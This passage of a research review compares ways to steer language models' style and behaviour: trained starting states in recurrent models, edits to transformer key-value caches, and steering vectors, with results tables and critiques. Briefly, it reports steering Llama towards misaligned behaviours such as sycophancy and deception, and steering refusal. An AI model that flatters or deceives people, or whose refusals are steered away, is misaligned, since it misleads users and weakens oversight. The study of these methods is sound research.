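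Gains on other tasks were smaller, at 4.8 points on one set of mathematics problems and 2.8 on another. Accuracy did not change at any of five values of α on Spider, a test of turning questions into SQL database queries. Young suggests this is because SQL queries vary little in their opening words, which leaves little for a starting state to steer.

### How the starting state fades

As in RWKV-7, each token multiplies what remains of the starting state by a gate that shrinks and partly erases it. In Qwen's recurrent layers, the gate is

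G_t = decay_t × (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ)

where decay_t is a single number, k_t is the current key and β_t sets how much to erase. Even without any erasing, a constant decay of 0.97 leaves only about 0.2% of S₀ after 200 tokens, though heads with a decay near 1 keep much more.

Young measured the fading by running Qwen on the same prompts, once with the trained starting state and once with a state of all zeros, and comparing the next-token probabilities at each position. The comparison used a ratio based on KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The ratio fell roughly exponentially and reached 0.03% at the last prompt token.

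Yet the answers differed almost immediately. In one run, the trained state turned 27 wrong answers into correct ones. Of these, 23 differed from the original answer at the first character, and the other four differed within the first 36 characters.

These two measurements are hard to reconcile. The probabilities at the last prompt token determine the first generated token, so if they had hardly changed, the first character should usually have stayed the same. Young infers that S₀ survives as a small "directional bias", just strong enough to change which token ranks first. That would require the top tokens to be nearly tied in most of the 23 cases, and Young doesn't report checking this. The difference may instead have been so large at the start of the prompt that 0.03% of it still mattered.

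The claim that the new opening caused the correct answer is also an inference, because Young counted first characters only for answers that improved. If answers that stayed wrong also began differently, a new opening alone would not explain the improvement. A direct test would give the original model the new first token and let it continue from a zero state.

Young does not say what the new first characters were. They may have marked a change of format, such as starting with code instead of an explanation. Young had turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which left the larger Qwen3.5-9B at 32.1%, below the 4B version. A trained starting state raised it to 76.1%. A gain this large suggests that the model could already solve many of these problems and that the state helped it answer in a suitable form. If so, the result is closer to style control than it appears from the accuracy scores.

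### Adding the learned term at every token

A simple remedy for fading is to keep adding the learned term. Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025), in *State-offset Tuning*, compared three versions on the original Mamba, often called Mamba-1:

| Method | Output at token t |
|---|---|
| Trained starting state | normal output + C_t(A₁ × … × A_t)h′ |
| Offset to the state | normal output + C_t h′ |
| Offset to the output | normal output + y′ |

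Here h′ and y′ are the learned terms, A is the decay at each token, and C_t determines how the model reads its state. Removing the product of decays removes the fading. The state offset affects only what the model reads at that token and isn't stored, so it can't build up. The output offset is in effect a trained steering vector inside the layer.

The researchers trained each method on four datasets. Spider scores are the percentage of correct queries. SAMSum tests summaries of conversations, and DART tests descriptions of data records. Both are scored by word overlap with reference texts. GLUE scores are averages over several language-understanding tests.

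| | Spider | SAMSum | DART | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prefix | 39.7 | 50.6 | 42.5 | 68.6 |
| Trained starting state | 51.8 | 50.0 | 46.2 | 77.4 |
| Offset to the output | 53.0 | 50.6 | 45.2 | 77.7 |
| Offset to the state | **57.4** | **50.9** | 47.0 | **78.5** |
| LoRA | 56.3 | 50.5 | **50.8** | 78.3 |

LoRA beat the trained starting state on all four, the reverse of Young's result on Qwen. Kang and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so the small gaps on SAMSum mean little. They also applied LoRA only to the recurrent part of each layer, although it works better elsewhere. In *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of State Space Models*, Galim, Kang and colleagues (2025) reached 61.8% on Spider by applying LoRA to each layer's output weights instead.

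The Spider scores also cast doubt on Young's explanation for the failure on SQL. A starting state trained on SQL did much better than a learned prefix, so a starting state can help with SQL queries. Young's state may have failed to help because it came from Python solutions.

Adding an offset at every token also helped on Qwen. In a separate set of ten runs, Young's version of the offset gained 27.1 points and the starting state S₀ gained 23.5, or 87% as much. Unlike the offset, S₀ adds no computation while the model writes.

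### Why Mamba-1 might differ

Young attributes the different results to the shape of the state. Mamba-1's state is diagonal, so each number decays by its own factor and never mixes with the others. Qwen's layers store full matrices, and erasing under one key can change several columns at once. Young suggests that a matrix can store relationships between features that a diagonal state cannot, and that starting-state training needs those relationships.

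This is a hypothesis, and the Falcon-H1 result fits it poorly. Galim and colleagues point out that Mamba-2, which Falcon-H1 uses, reduces the decay to a single number. All the entries in a head therefore shrink together without mixing, yet the trained state matched LoRA on Falcon-H1. Mamba-2's larger state might still matter, but the experiments also differ in other ways, such as the attention layers in Young's models, which Mamba-1 lacks.

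The amount of data may be a better explanation. Young trained on about 48 solutions, while Kang and colleagues used 6,918 examples for Spider and 62,659 for DART. Changing the weights can easily cause overfitting with so few examples, so training a starting state may be safer because it leaves the weights unchanged. LoRA's greater freedom becomes useful when there are thousands of examples.

As a control, Young also tested prefix tuning on a pure transformer, Qwen2.5-3B. This method, which puts trained keys and values in front of the text, lowered accuracy by 13.9 points on average and failed in all nine runs (three learning rates with three random seeds each). Young takes this as a sign that recurrence matters. But the transformer was an older and smaller model, and the two methods begin training differently. A starting state of zero leaves the model unchanged, while any added prefix immediately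 takes some attention away from the real text. Training a prefix for the attention layers of Qwen3.5-4B would have been a fairer comparison.

Galim and colleagues proved that, in a simple recurrent layer, every prefix has a starting state with the same effect on the later output. Under mild conditions, prefixes can reproduce the effect of every starting state only if they have at least as many vectors as each channel's state has entries. For example, suppose a state has two entries, which are multiplied by 0.5 and 0.9 at each step before the same input is added to both. Starting from zero, one input p can only produce (p, p). Two inputs can produce any state, and −2.5 followed by 2.25 gives (1, 0). These inputs are freely chosen numbers rather than words, so a trained starting state need not match any written prompt.

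### Music, voices and prose

None of these experiments measured prose style, and neither did *State Tuning* (Liu, Li and Lin, 2025), which proposed four ways to train the state of a 7-billion-parameter RWKV-7 model. It tested knowledge and reasoning, and according to a footnote to its results table, only the untuned model's scores are valid. The available evidence on style comes from music and speech.

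In *Adaptable Symbolic Music Infilling with MIDI-RWKV*, Zhou-Zheng and Pasquier (2025) trained a small RWKV-7 to fill in missing bars of written music. They then trained a starting state on the melodies of 99 pop songs, which took about four minutes, and tested it on 810 other songs from the same collection. The pitch and rhythm scores below compare eight generated bars with the originals, and higher is better. The last column shows how 28 listeners ranked four versions of each clip, from 1 (best) to 4.

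| | Pitch | Rhythm | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original music | – | – | 2.06 |
| Untuned model | 0.287 | 0.884 | 2.78 |
| Small LoRA | 0.302 | 0.885 | 2.81 |
| Large LoRA | 0.310 | 0.883 | not tested |
| Trained starting state | **0.352** | **0.908** | **2.36** |

Listeners clearly preferred clips made with the starting state to those made with the small LoRA, which had about as many trainable parameters. A state trained on only four waltzes also improved pitch and rhythm. But the listeners ranked the clips by overall preference, not by how well they matched pop style, and the automatic scores measure closeness to a single melody. The experiment therefore shows that the state made the music better suited to these songs, but it measures style only indirectly.

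Zhou-Zheng and Pasquier also found less fading than Young. They measured the distance between the model's internal states with and without the trained start, and it did not shrink much over time. This is consistent with Young's result, because a state can stay different without changing the next token much. Each version also generated its own music, so part of the distance probably came from the different notes.

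They trained three starting states on different selections of 99 songs. All three scored about equally well, but two led the model into almost the same region of its state space and the third led it into a different one. They say that several tuned states cannot be used together. *State Soup* averaged states successfully, but those states came from reading examples of one task. Averaging two trained states from different regions could work much less well.

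*Lina-Speech* (Lemerle, Obin and colleagues, 2024) trained starting states to set the voice of a recurrent text-to-speech model. Each state was trained on 3 to 15 minutes of one person's speech, which took under 20 seconds on average. Each head's starting matrix could be as simple as the outer product of one value vector and one key vector, with little or no loss in quality.

Listeners rated how closely the speech resembled the target speaker, from 1 to 5. On audiobook voices, the trained states scored 3.97, compared with 3.45 for Parler-TTS, a larger model that takes a written description of the voice. On recordings labelled by emotion or speaking style, the trained states scored 3.66, Parler-TTS 3.39 and real recordings 4.71. The two systems are different models with different training, so the trained states' higher scores may not come from using a state instead of a text prompt. The study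 did not compare the trained states with LoRA. Listeners also rated naturalness, but they did not score emotion or style separately.

Speech generated from a trained starting state sometimes had errors in the first words, which a short audio prompt could fix. With only 1 to 20 excerpts of speech, training a starting state could give worse results than prompting the same model with a single clip. Someone with only a few pages in a style might likewise get better results by putting them in the prompt.

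## Editing the stored keys and values of a transformer

A transformer has no recurrent starting state to train, but one can edit its key-value cache instead, either before the model generates each new word or only once, after it has read the prompt.

### Nudging GPT-2 at every word

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) steered a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 towards a topic or sentiment by changing its cached keys and values before each new token. The user describes the target with a word list or a small classifier. With a word list, the score is the natural logarithm of the total probability the model gives the listed words as its next token. For example, an edit that increases the total probability of a list of science words from 0.02 to 0.1 raises the score from −3.9 to −2.3.

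For each new token, the program

1. scores the model's current prediction,
2. calculates how each stored key and value affects the score (the gradient),
3. shifts the keys and values so as to raise the score,
4. repeats this 3 to 10 times, then samples a token from the new prediction.

The update in step 3 is

ΔH ← ΔH + α × g / ‖g‖^γ

H is the stored keys and values, and ΔH is the total shift added to them, which starts at zero. The gradient is g, its length is ‖g‖, α is the step size, and γ sets how strongly the gradient is normalized by its length.

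Without constraints, these updates soon produce unnatural text that satisfies the classifier, so Dathathri and colleagues added two safeguards. The first penalizes moving the next-token probabilities away from the original model's. The second samples from a weighted geometric mean of the edited and original probabilities. With a weight of 0.9 on the edited probabilities, a word that the edit raised from 0.001 to 0.5 gets a probability of about 0.27 before rescaling.

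Human annotators then judged topic or sentiment and rated fluency from 1 to 5. "Best of several" means the program generated several passages, discarded repetitive ones and kept the highest-scoring one.

| | On topic | Fluency | Right sentiment | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| GPT-2, best of several | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Edited cache | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
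| Edited cache, best of several | **51.7%** | 3.52 | **73.7%** | 3.29 |

Editing accounted for most of the control over topic and reduced fluency only slightly. For sentiment, editing alone did no better than picking the best of several unedited passages, and the text was much less fluent. Sentiment control worked well only when the two methods were combined.

Success also varied by topic, ranging from 27.2% for military matters to 69.4% for politics with the best-of-several version. Some passages mentioned their target topic only briefly. One that began "The issue focused" and was steered towards space was mostly about an attack on a Kurdish checkpoint and the use of drones, but it did mention "space technology research".

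Still, the edit did more than insert listed words. A simpler method that directly raised the probability of those words produced on-topic text 35.7% of the time, against 47.8% for the edited cache in the same comparison. Dathathri and colleagues point out that related words not on the list also became more likely. However, editing the cache is slow because every token needs several extra passes through the model.

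### One edit after the prompt

Belitsky and colleagues compute the change in advance and apply it once. Their cache steering starts from pairs of prompts that contain solved examples. In the positive prompt the examples include the reasoning, and in the negative prompt they give only the answers. Both prompts end with the same question and the marker that opens the assistant's reply. The researchers compute two difference-in-means vectors at every layer, S_K from the last token's keys and S_V from its values. After the model has read a new prompt, the program changes one token's key K and value V at every layer:

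K* = K + c_K × S_K

V* = V + c_V × S_V

Here c_K and c_V are the steering strengths. The edit works best on the same kind of token that the vectors came from, usually the last one before the reply. The method adds a neutral token, such as a line break, after that token so that the edited entry is already stored and attention can read it when the model predicts its first word.

Edits to the cache do not build up from layer to layer, because each layer's entry has already been computed. Suppose a program adds 1 to the residual stream at each of three layers. Each addition carries into the later layers, so after the third layer the stream has shifted by 3, not counting how the layers respond to the change. If the program instead adds 1 to each layer's cached entry, each entry shifts by 1 and stays there.

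But this holds only for the edited entry. A new token attends to that entry at every layer, and each time this adds to the new token's residual stream. The new token's own keys and values then carry some of the change into the cache. The build-up is limited because each addition is scaled by the new token's attention weight on the edited entry.

Cache steering took about 10 milliseconds per token on one H100 graphics processor, the same as the unsteered model, while activation steering took about 15. The gap widened when the model answered 16 prompts at once. Much of the difference may come from the software that interrupts the model at each token, since adding a vector takes very little arithmetic.

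The main effect on the writing was longer answers. Across four reasoning benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B's average answer grew from 156 tokens to 297. Asking the model to think step by step raised the average only to 175.

### Five reasoning styles

Belitsky and colleagues also tested whether the edit could set the format of an answer. They wrote out the reasoning for 20 science questions in five formats and computed a vector for each format. They then applied the vectors to SmolLM2-360M, a very small chat model, as it answered 20 other questions.

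| Style | Format | Outputs that matched | Figure in the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise reasoning | "Step 1", "Step 2" | 95% | – |
| Causal chain | If, then, therefore | 95% | – |
| Analogy | "This is similar to" | 90% | – |
| Strategy and execution | A strategy, then a solution | 35% | Half |
| Annotated deduction | Premise and inference in brackets | 15% | One in ten |

The paper does not explain why the figures for the two weak styles differ. With 20 outputs per style, the gap is three outputs for one style and one output for the other. With either set of figures, three styles worked almost every time and two usually failed.

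The failures were partial. Every strategy answer began with "Strategy:", but half of them repeated the word in a loop. The researchers had not tuned the steering strength for each style and suspect it was too high. Most of the annotated deductions opened with a word or phrase in brackets and then continued as ordinary prose. The researchers suggest that the format was rare in the model's training data.

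The paper does not mention any prompt instruction asking for a style, so the vectors apparently produced the formats without one. It also does not report how often the unsteered model used each format, with or without being asked to. The test therefore does not show whether the vectors work better than the obvious alternative, a prompt such as "Answer in numbered steps".

These formats are also easy to steer towards, because each has a characteristic opening that shapes what follows. Matching the format also doesn't show that an answer makes sense. The model steered towards analogy was asked what happens when a planet starts to rotate faster. It wrote that, just like Earth, planets with higher rotation rates tend to have more massive cores. The answer has the form of an analogy, but its claim is wrong and doesn't address the question.

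### Which entries carry a style

One token's entry in the cache can affect a whole reply. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, found that a few tokens often matter much more than the rest. They fine-tuned three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 12 narrow tasks, such as always answering in German or writing only in lowercase. Each fine-tuned model then read a prompt, and the original model wrote the reply from the resulting cache.

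When the original model received a fine-tuned model's cache, it generally adopted that model's habit, although lowercase writing reached only about 48% on one model. In the reverse test, a fine-tuned model that received the original model's cache mostly lost its habit. Skills such as extracting structured records mostly did not transfer, so the cache seems to convey style better than ability.

Loos and Eberle then swapped the cache one token at a time and measured how far the next-word probabilities moved. For the habits of writing in German or in lowercase, much of the change came from the system prompt and the chat template (the fixed markers around each message), and little came from the user's own words. The last token before the reply added a moderate shift for most such habits and a large one for dispositions such as giving bad medical advice.

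This supports editing the last token, though it also suggests that the system prompt might be a better place to edit for some styles. But the system prompt's tokens were the same in every training example, so fine-tuning may have trained the model to store the style there. A style that comes from an ordinary prompt could be stored elsewhere.

### Why values tolerate editing and keys do not

Cache steering can edit both keys and values, but Belitsky and colleagues' search for the best settings put the key strength at zero in almost every case. Pustovit (2026) showed the harm from editing keys more directly in *Knowledge Packs*. At a strength of 1, adding differences between two prompts to both keys and values left only 27% of outputs coherent, while changing only the values left all of them coherent.

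Pustovit attributes this to how models encode position. Llama, Qwen and many other models use rotary position embedding, which rotates each key by an angle that depends on its token's position in the text. They rotate queries in the same way, so the match between a query and a key depends on the distance between their tokens, but they do not rotate values.

Suppose a word has the key (1, 0) before rotation, and each position adds a quarter turn. At position 1 the stored key is (0, 1), and at position 3 it is (0, −1). Their average is (0, 0), which has a dot product of zero with every query, even though both keys came from the same word. If the word's value is (1, 0) in both places, the average value is also (1, 0).

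Rotation may not be the whole explanation, because when two keys come from the same position, they and their difference all have the same rotation. Pustovit's pairs had matching structure and variable names, so some of their tokens may have been at the same positions.

Keys are sensitive for a second reason, because attention weights must sum to one and raising one token's weight therefore lowers all the others (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*). With three tokens whose match scores are all 0, each gets a weight of one third. If a key edit raises one score to 3, that token's weight rises to 0.91 and the other two fall to 0.05 each. With the original equal weights, adding d to one token's value changes the head's output by exactly d/3 and leaves the other tokens' contributions unchanged.

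Zeng and colleagues used this to make models follow the system prompt when the user's request conflicts with it, for example by asking for a different language. They enlarged the stored values of the system's instruction and shrank those of the user's. On one set of conflicts, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt 6.6% of the time without the edit and 85.6% with it. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system prompt raised the rate to only 10.8%. The edit amplifies an instruction already in the prompt, so it cannot add a style that the prompt doesn't describe.

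*Plug and Play Language Models* changed both keys and values and still produced readable text. It used GPT-2, which does not use rotary embedding, and it computed each change from gradients for the specific entry being edited instead of taking the change from another text.

### How strongly value edits change style

Pustovit tested value steering on coding style. He wrote 30 pairs of code examples, one careful about errors and the other sloppy, and added the difference between their stored values to the cache. The score, from 0 to 9, counts defensive patterns in the model's code for 15 tasks. Coherence here is the share of outputs that were valid code.

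| Steering strength | Qwen3-8B score | Coherence | Llama-3.1-8B score | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 100% | 1.47 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.13 | 100% | 2.00 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 1.60 | 100% | **2.47** | 100% |
| 2 | **1.93** | 100% | 2.33 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 20% | 1.93 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.00 | 27% | 1.33 | 93% |
| Text in the prompt instead | 3.67 | – | 3.80 | – |

On both models, the edit at its best strength achieved about 43% of the improvement that text in the prompt did. Qwen scored best at strength 2 but produced mostly broken code at strength 3, so the safe range was narrow. Editing only the middle third of the layers gave the full effect on Qwen and most of it on Llama, while editing the last third did almost nothing.

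Pustovit also added a second vector, for well-documented code. With both vectors, Qwen scored 1.67 for defensive code and 3.40 for documentation. With only the defensive vector it scored 1.27 for defensive code, and with only the documentation vector it scored 3.80 for documentation. The two styles combined without much loss. But the defensive vector had scored 1.93 at the same strength in the first test, so with only 15 tasks, differences of this size may be noise.

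In a test closer to ordinary prose, Pustovit loaded the cached keys and values of a few reference paragraphs into Qwen and asked it 200 factual questions while steering the values towards formal, detailed writing. At a strength of 0.7, his formality score for the answers rose from 0.20 to 0.24 and their length rose from 35 words to 45, with no loss of accuracy. At a strength of 2, formality reached 0.32, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 40.5%.

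With the paragraphs in the prompt as text, a written style instruction raised formality from 0.13 to 0.26, and accuracy was 77.5%. However, the two comparisons have different baselines. Without any steering, answers averaged 35 words with the loaded cache and 11 with the text. In Pustovit's main experiment, the two gave identical outputs on 700 questions, so something else about the prompts must have differed here. He had found that leaving out the chat template when building a cache lowered accuracy by about six points, so small differences in format can affect results.

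### Joining and blending two caches

Since a cache is a list of entries, one can append the cache of one prompt to that of another. Pustovit tried this on 200 questions that required facts from more than one passage.

| How Qwen received the passages | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Read together in one pass | 84.0% |
| Read separately, caches joined | 78.0% |
| Second passage read with the first one's cache loaded | 84.5% |

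Pustovit attributes the loss to position, because both separately built caches start at position 0. The third method continues the numbering correctly, but it also lets the model attend to the first passage while it processes the second, which matters when a question links the two. The six-point gap therefore combines two problems, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes. Rotating the second cache's keys to the right positions, without processing the passage again, would separate them.

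Processing the second passage after the first is also ordinary prompting, so joining the caches of "write formally" and "write about the sea" this way would have the same effect as a prompt with both instructions. A new effect requires mixing the stored keys and values themselves.

Two caches usually differ in size, unlike two recurrent states. Even if they are the same size, the fifth token of one prompt may have nothing to do with the fifth token of the other, and averaging would then combine the values of unrelated words. Averaging keys from the same position avoids the rotation problem, but the result may match neither prompt's queries well. Blending probably works best when the prompts differ in only a few words and only the values are averaged.

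In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a blend of two personas. One system prompt described a terse emergency nurse, and the other Priya, an anxious and apologetic programmer. They asked Llama-3.1-8B why a sourdough starter had died. While the model answered as the nurse, they mixed its cache at layers 9 to 20 with the cache from a separate run in which it answered as Priya.

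The table shows how often each persona's typical words appeared per 100 words. Priya's include "um", "oh no" and "bootcamp". The nurse's list also contains words about bread, so it partly measures whether the answer stayed on topic. The last column is the number of different words divided by the total, which falls when the text is repetitive.

| Priya's share of the cache | Priya's words | Nurse and bread words | Word variety |
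|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.57 | 9.29 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 3.15 | 3.39 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 15.52 | 1.82 | 0.77 |

The half-and-half blend produced a fifth as many of Priya's words as full replacement did. It also produced far fewer of the nurse's words and bread words than the 25% blend, so the model did not sound like an even mix of the two personas. The evidence is thin because the test used only one question, one pair of personas and ten 50-token answers per setting. Damaged text can also contain "um" and "oh no", so counting them can make it look like the speech of an anxious character.

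The choice of layers mattered too. Replacing the cache at every layer gave 24.8 of Priya's words per 100, but the text became repetitive, with phrases such as "three months, three months, three months". Replacing only the first eight layers had almost no effect. In a small test on longer answers, replacing layers 9 to 20 gave 11.9 per 100, almost the same as the 11.7 from prompting the model to be Priya.

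The replacement cache also contained the words Priya had already written in her own run. To separate their effect from that of her system prompt, Sun and colleagues built both caches from the same reply, so that only the system prompts differed. Replacing layers 9 to 20 still gave 10.7 of Priya's words per 100, but word variety fell to 0.60. Replacing every layer gave only 3.3 per 100, so much of the earlier effect of replacing every layer had probably come from the words she had already written.

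Another way to avoid averaging is to add new entries and let attention select among them. *Memory Inception* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) converts a written description into keys and values and attaches them at a few selected layers. It stores the keys before rotation, so the entries are not tied to a position in the text. The paper tests the method by steering two models towards personality traits. The score is the change in the target trait minus unwanted changes in other traits, so it is negative when the other traits change more.

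| Test | Model | Prompt | Activation steering | Added entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality questionnaire | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.645 | 0.185 | **0.775** |
| Personality questionnaire | Qwen3-30B | **0.355** | 0.115 | 0.270 |
| Free writing | Llama-3.1-8B | **−0.524** | −0.874 | −0.602 |
| Free writing | Qwen3-30B | 0.260 | −0.926 | **0.440** |

The added entries beat activation steering in all four tests and the prompt in two. They can also be changed partway through a conversation without altering the visible text. When the desired style switched during a dialogue, Qwen followed the new style more closely with added entries than with a prompt fixed at the start (0.816 against 0.438), but the judged quality of its replies fell from 8.54 to 7.75. A new instruction in the conversation would have been a stronger baseline than the fixed prompt.

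## Which styles and topics can be steered, and how reliably

Most of the researchers above tested their methods on a few targets, such as weddings, positive sentiment or an anxious programmer. Two other studies added steering vectors to the residual stream to steer models towards many kinds of target under the same conditions.

### Fifty behaviours on one model

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (also listed as *What Can We Actually Steer?*), Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B towards 50 behaviours in five groups. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts calling for it and five calling for its opposite or something neutral, then paired each prompt with 20 questions. They computed a difference-in-means vector from these 200 examples and added it at layer 15. GPT-4.1 then scored 1,000 answers per behaviour from 0 to 100. For comparison, they gave the same model a one-line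 prompt saying who or what to be.

| Group | Examples | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion, neuroticism | **90.8** | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | Sycophancy, deception | **71.3** | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | Pirate, vegan advocate | 67.1 | **88.7** |
| Public figures | Marie Curie, Albert Einstein | 51.4 | **89.1** |

In the fifth group, style and format cues, steering worked well for double spacing but often scored below the baseline for capital letters.

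These scores measure only the target trait, so an answer can score highly for neuroticism while ignoring the question. Steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance to the question and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 80 and about 88 for prompted answers. The hallucination score was more than 60 points higher with steering than with prompting GPT-4.1, but an incoherent model will probably make false statements whatever vector it receives.

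Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change how a model speaks but cannot supply the knowledge that a role such as Marie Curie requires. But a one-line prompt scored 89.1, so Llama must already have had much of that knowledge, and the steering vector apparently failed to make the model use it.

The groups' ranking also depends on steering strength. When Bas and Novak varied the strength, persona archetypes and style cues reached the highest peak scores, at modest strengths, while personality traits peaked lower and declined sooner. They do not state which strengths they used for the main comparison, so the low score for archetypes there may partly reflect oversteering, which would also explain the poor coherence. The result for public figures is more reliable because they did worst in both experiments.

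Across the 50 behaviours, vectors whose positive and negative examples differed more did not tend to work better. The correlation between this separation and the trait score was −0.045. The paper describes separation once as a difference in activations and once as a difference in trait scores, so it is unclear which of the two the correlation refers to.

Using more examples helped. Bas and Novak found that ten examples were enough to find a usable direction and that a hundred or more made it less noisy. In their plot, which covers only the vegan persona, vectors from small datasets worked best at low strengths, while vectors from larger ones kept improving as the strength rose. This makes sense because raising the strength also amplifies any error in the vector.

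### Why the effect rises and then falls

As the strength grew, trait expression in this study rose to a peak and then fell. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* derives a possible reason from a simplified language model. In that model, steering changes the probability of each token as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(αM)

M is the average logarithm of the token's probability in the target examples minus the same average in the contrasting examples. After the multiplication, the model rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose that someone steers a model towards joy, and that it has three possible next words, "the" (M = 0), "happy" (M = 1) and "joy" (M = 2):

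| Strength α | "the" | "happy" | "joy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

As α increases, the probability of "happy" first rises, then falls as "joy", which has a higher M, becomes more likely. The combined probability of the two target words never falls, but at α = 6 the model writes almost nothing except "joy". A judge's score for the trait can then fall because the text no longer makes sense.

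The theory also predicts that, at small steering strengths, the model's prediction error on ordinary text grows with the square of the strength, so doubling the strength roughly quadruples the increase in error.

Real transformers also normalize their activations, which keeps a vector's direction but largely discards its size. At very high strengths, the steering vector outweighs everything else, so the prediction no longer depends on the prompt. The researchers found the predicted patterns in 11 models, using 12 targets that included traits and topics. At a strength of 200, the most likely next words for the mathematics vector included "algebra" and "Pythagorean". The judged presence of a target mostly rose along an S-shaped curve, except in some cases where punctuation took over.

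The best strength also varies with the prompt and the target. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested steering in three small chat models with 150 targets, 50 prompts and up to 45 strengths. A judge labelled the steering in 1.4 million answers as too weak, successful or too strong. Difference-in-means vectors succeeded in 16–22% of cases, although these rates include many strengths that were bound to fail. For some targets, a small increase in strength was enough to go from no effect to broken text, while others had a wide usable range. The prompt also mattered, but less than the target.

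Fan and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the outcome of steering from the activations at the first few generated tokens. It was fairly accurate even for new targets, so a program could use it to abandon a bad setting before the model finishes its answer.

### From a general aim to an exact phrase

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested how much the specificity of a target matters. They covered personality, sentiment and language features, with eight targets at each of three levels. One of the language features was redundancy:

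| Level | Target | What the answer should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1: what to express | Increase redundancy | Repeat and elaborate its points |
| 2: how to express it | Paraphrase immediately | Restate a phrase straight after using it |
| 3: exact wording | Use "(i.e.," | Contain those characters |

The researchers steered three chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with difference-in-means vectors and with RePS, a method that trains a vector on pairs of matching and non-matching answers. They tuned the steering strength for each target on a separate set of questions. A model judge scored each answer from 0 to 4 on how well it matched the target, how well it followed the request and how fluent it was. The table shows the harmonic mean of these three scores, averaged over the three models. The harmonic mean is low if any one of the scores is low.

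| Target | Level | Instruction | Instruction and three examples | Difference-in-means | RePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language features | 1 | 2.67 | **2.87** | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| | 2 | 2.98 | **3.32** | 2.77 | 2.36 |
| | 3 | 2.89 | **3.19** | 0.29 | 1.53 |
| Personality | 1 | 2.74 | **3.17** | 2.82 | 2.90 |
| | 2 | 3.02 | **3.43** | 3.05 | 3.31 |
| | 3 | 3.28 | **3.49** | 0.07 | 1.23 |
| Sentiment | 1 | 3.15 | **3.39** | 2.69 | 2.92 |
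| | 2 | 3.17 | **3.33** | 2.56 | 2.57 |
| | 3 | 2.79 | **2.93** | 0.03 | 1.18 |

At level 1, steering beat a plain instruction for language features and personality but not for sentiment. Adding three examples to the instruction removed that advantage. Xu and colleagues report that steering fell substantially behind at level 2, except on personality, where RePS still beat the plain instruction. At level 3, steering did much worse in all three domains.

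Steering often expressed a level 1 target more strongly than the instruction did, but scored lower on other measures. On Gemma-2-9B, difference-in-means scored 3.16 for expressing personality, compared with 2.57 for the instruction. For following the request, it scored 3.28, compared with 3.83 for the instruction.

At level 3, difference-in-means barely steered the models. The search for a good strength usually gave a value of 1, the lowest for any target, and the scores were close to those of the unsteered models. A likely reason is that the method adds the same vector at every token, while "(i.e.," belongs in only one or two places. A prompt, by contrast, can quote the phrase. RePS did better, so the way the vector is computed also matters.

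Broad targets can also be hard. In a separate test of reasoning patterns, such as deducing conclusions from premises, RePS averaged 2.24 at level 1, while the plain instruction averaged 3.26. Fan and colleagues also found that narrow formatting targets, such as using emojis or capital letters, were the hardest. Difference-in-means succeeded on these 9–12% of the time, compared with 21–30% for behaviours such as asking a clarifying question.

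### Variation between models and inputs

A method that works on one model may fail on another. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. One of the methods, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual by comparing the model's final word predictions with those of an earlier layer. On a truthfulness test, it raised the accuracy of the original 7-billion-parameter Llama from 26% to 32%. Most other models gained nothing, and Qwen 2 72B fell from 44% to 39%.

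The other two methods condense solved examples into a vector. A task vector is an activation recorded after five examples, and it replaces the activation at one layer. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, and it is added to the activation. Da Silva and colleagues tried both on 11 simple tasks, such as giving opposites or translating words, and measured how often each reached at least 90% of the accuracy of prompting with five examples. Function vectors did so in 20% of model–task pairs with the default settings and in 52% with the best settings. Task vectors did so in 35%, even with the best layer for each pair.

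None of these tests measured style or topic. The closest was translation out of English, which requires the model to write in another language. Function vectors did poorly at it on many models. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' architectures but found no clear pattern that explained the failures.

Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, asked whether steering keeps working when the prompt changes and nobody retunes the strength. Their questions offered two answers, one of which showed a behaviour such as refusal. A method had to pass three tests:

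- **Control:** the average probability of the target answer had to reach 0.70 and rise by at least 0.15, with further limits on accuracy and variance.
- **General ability:** accuracy on unrelated exams could fall by no more than two points.
- **Robustness:** the method had to keep at least 80% of its score under every change to the prompt or the vector's training data.

The full verdicts are for refusal, which was tested with two steering methods on four models. None of the eight combinations passed the control test. Difference-in-means passed the ability test on all four models, while vectors from a trained classifier passed it on none. Only difference-in-means on Gemma-7B passed the robustness test.

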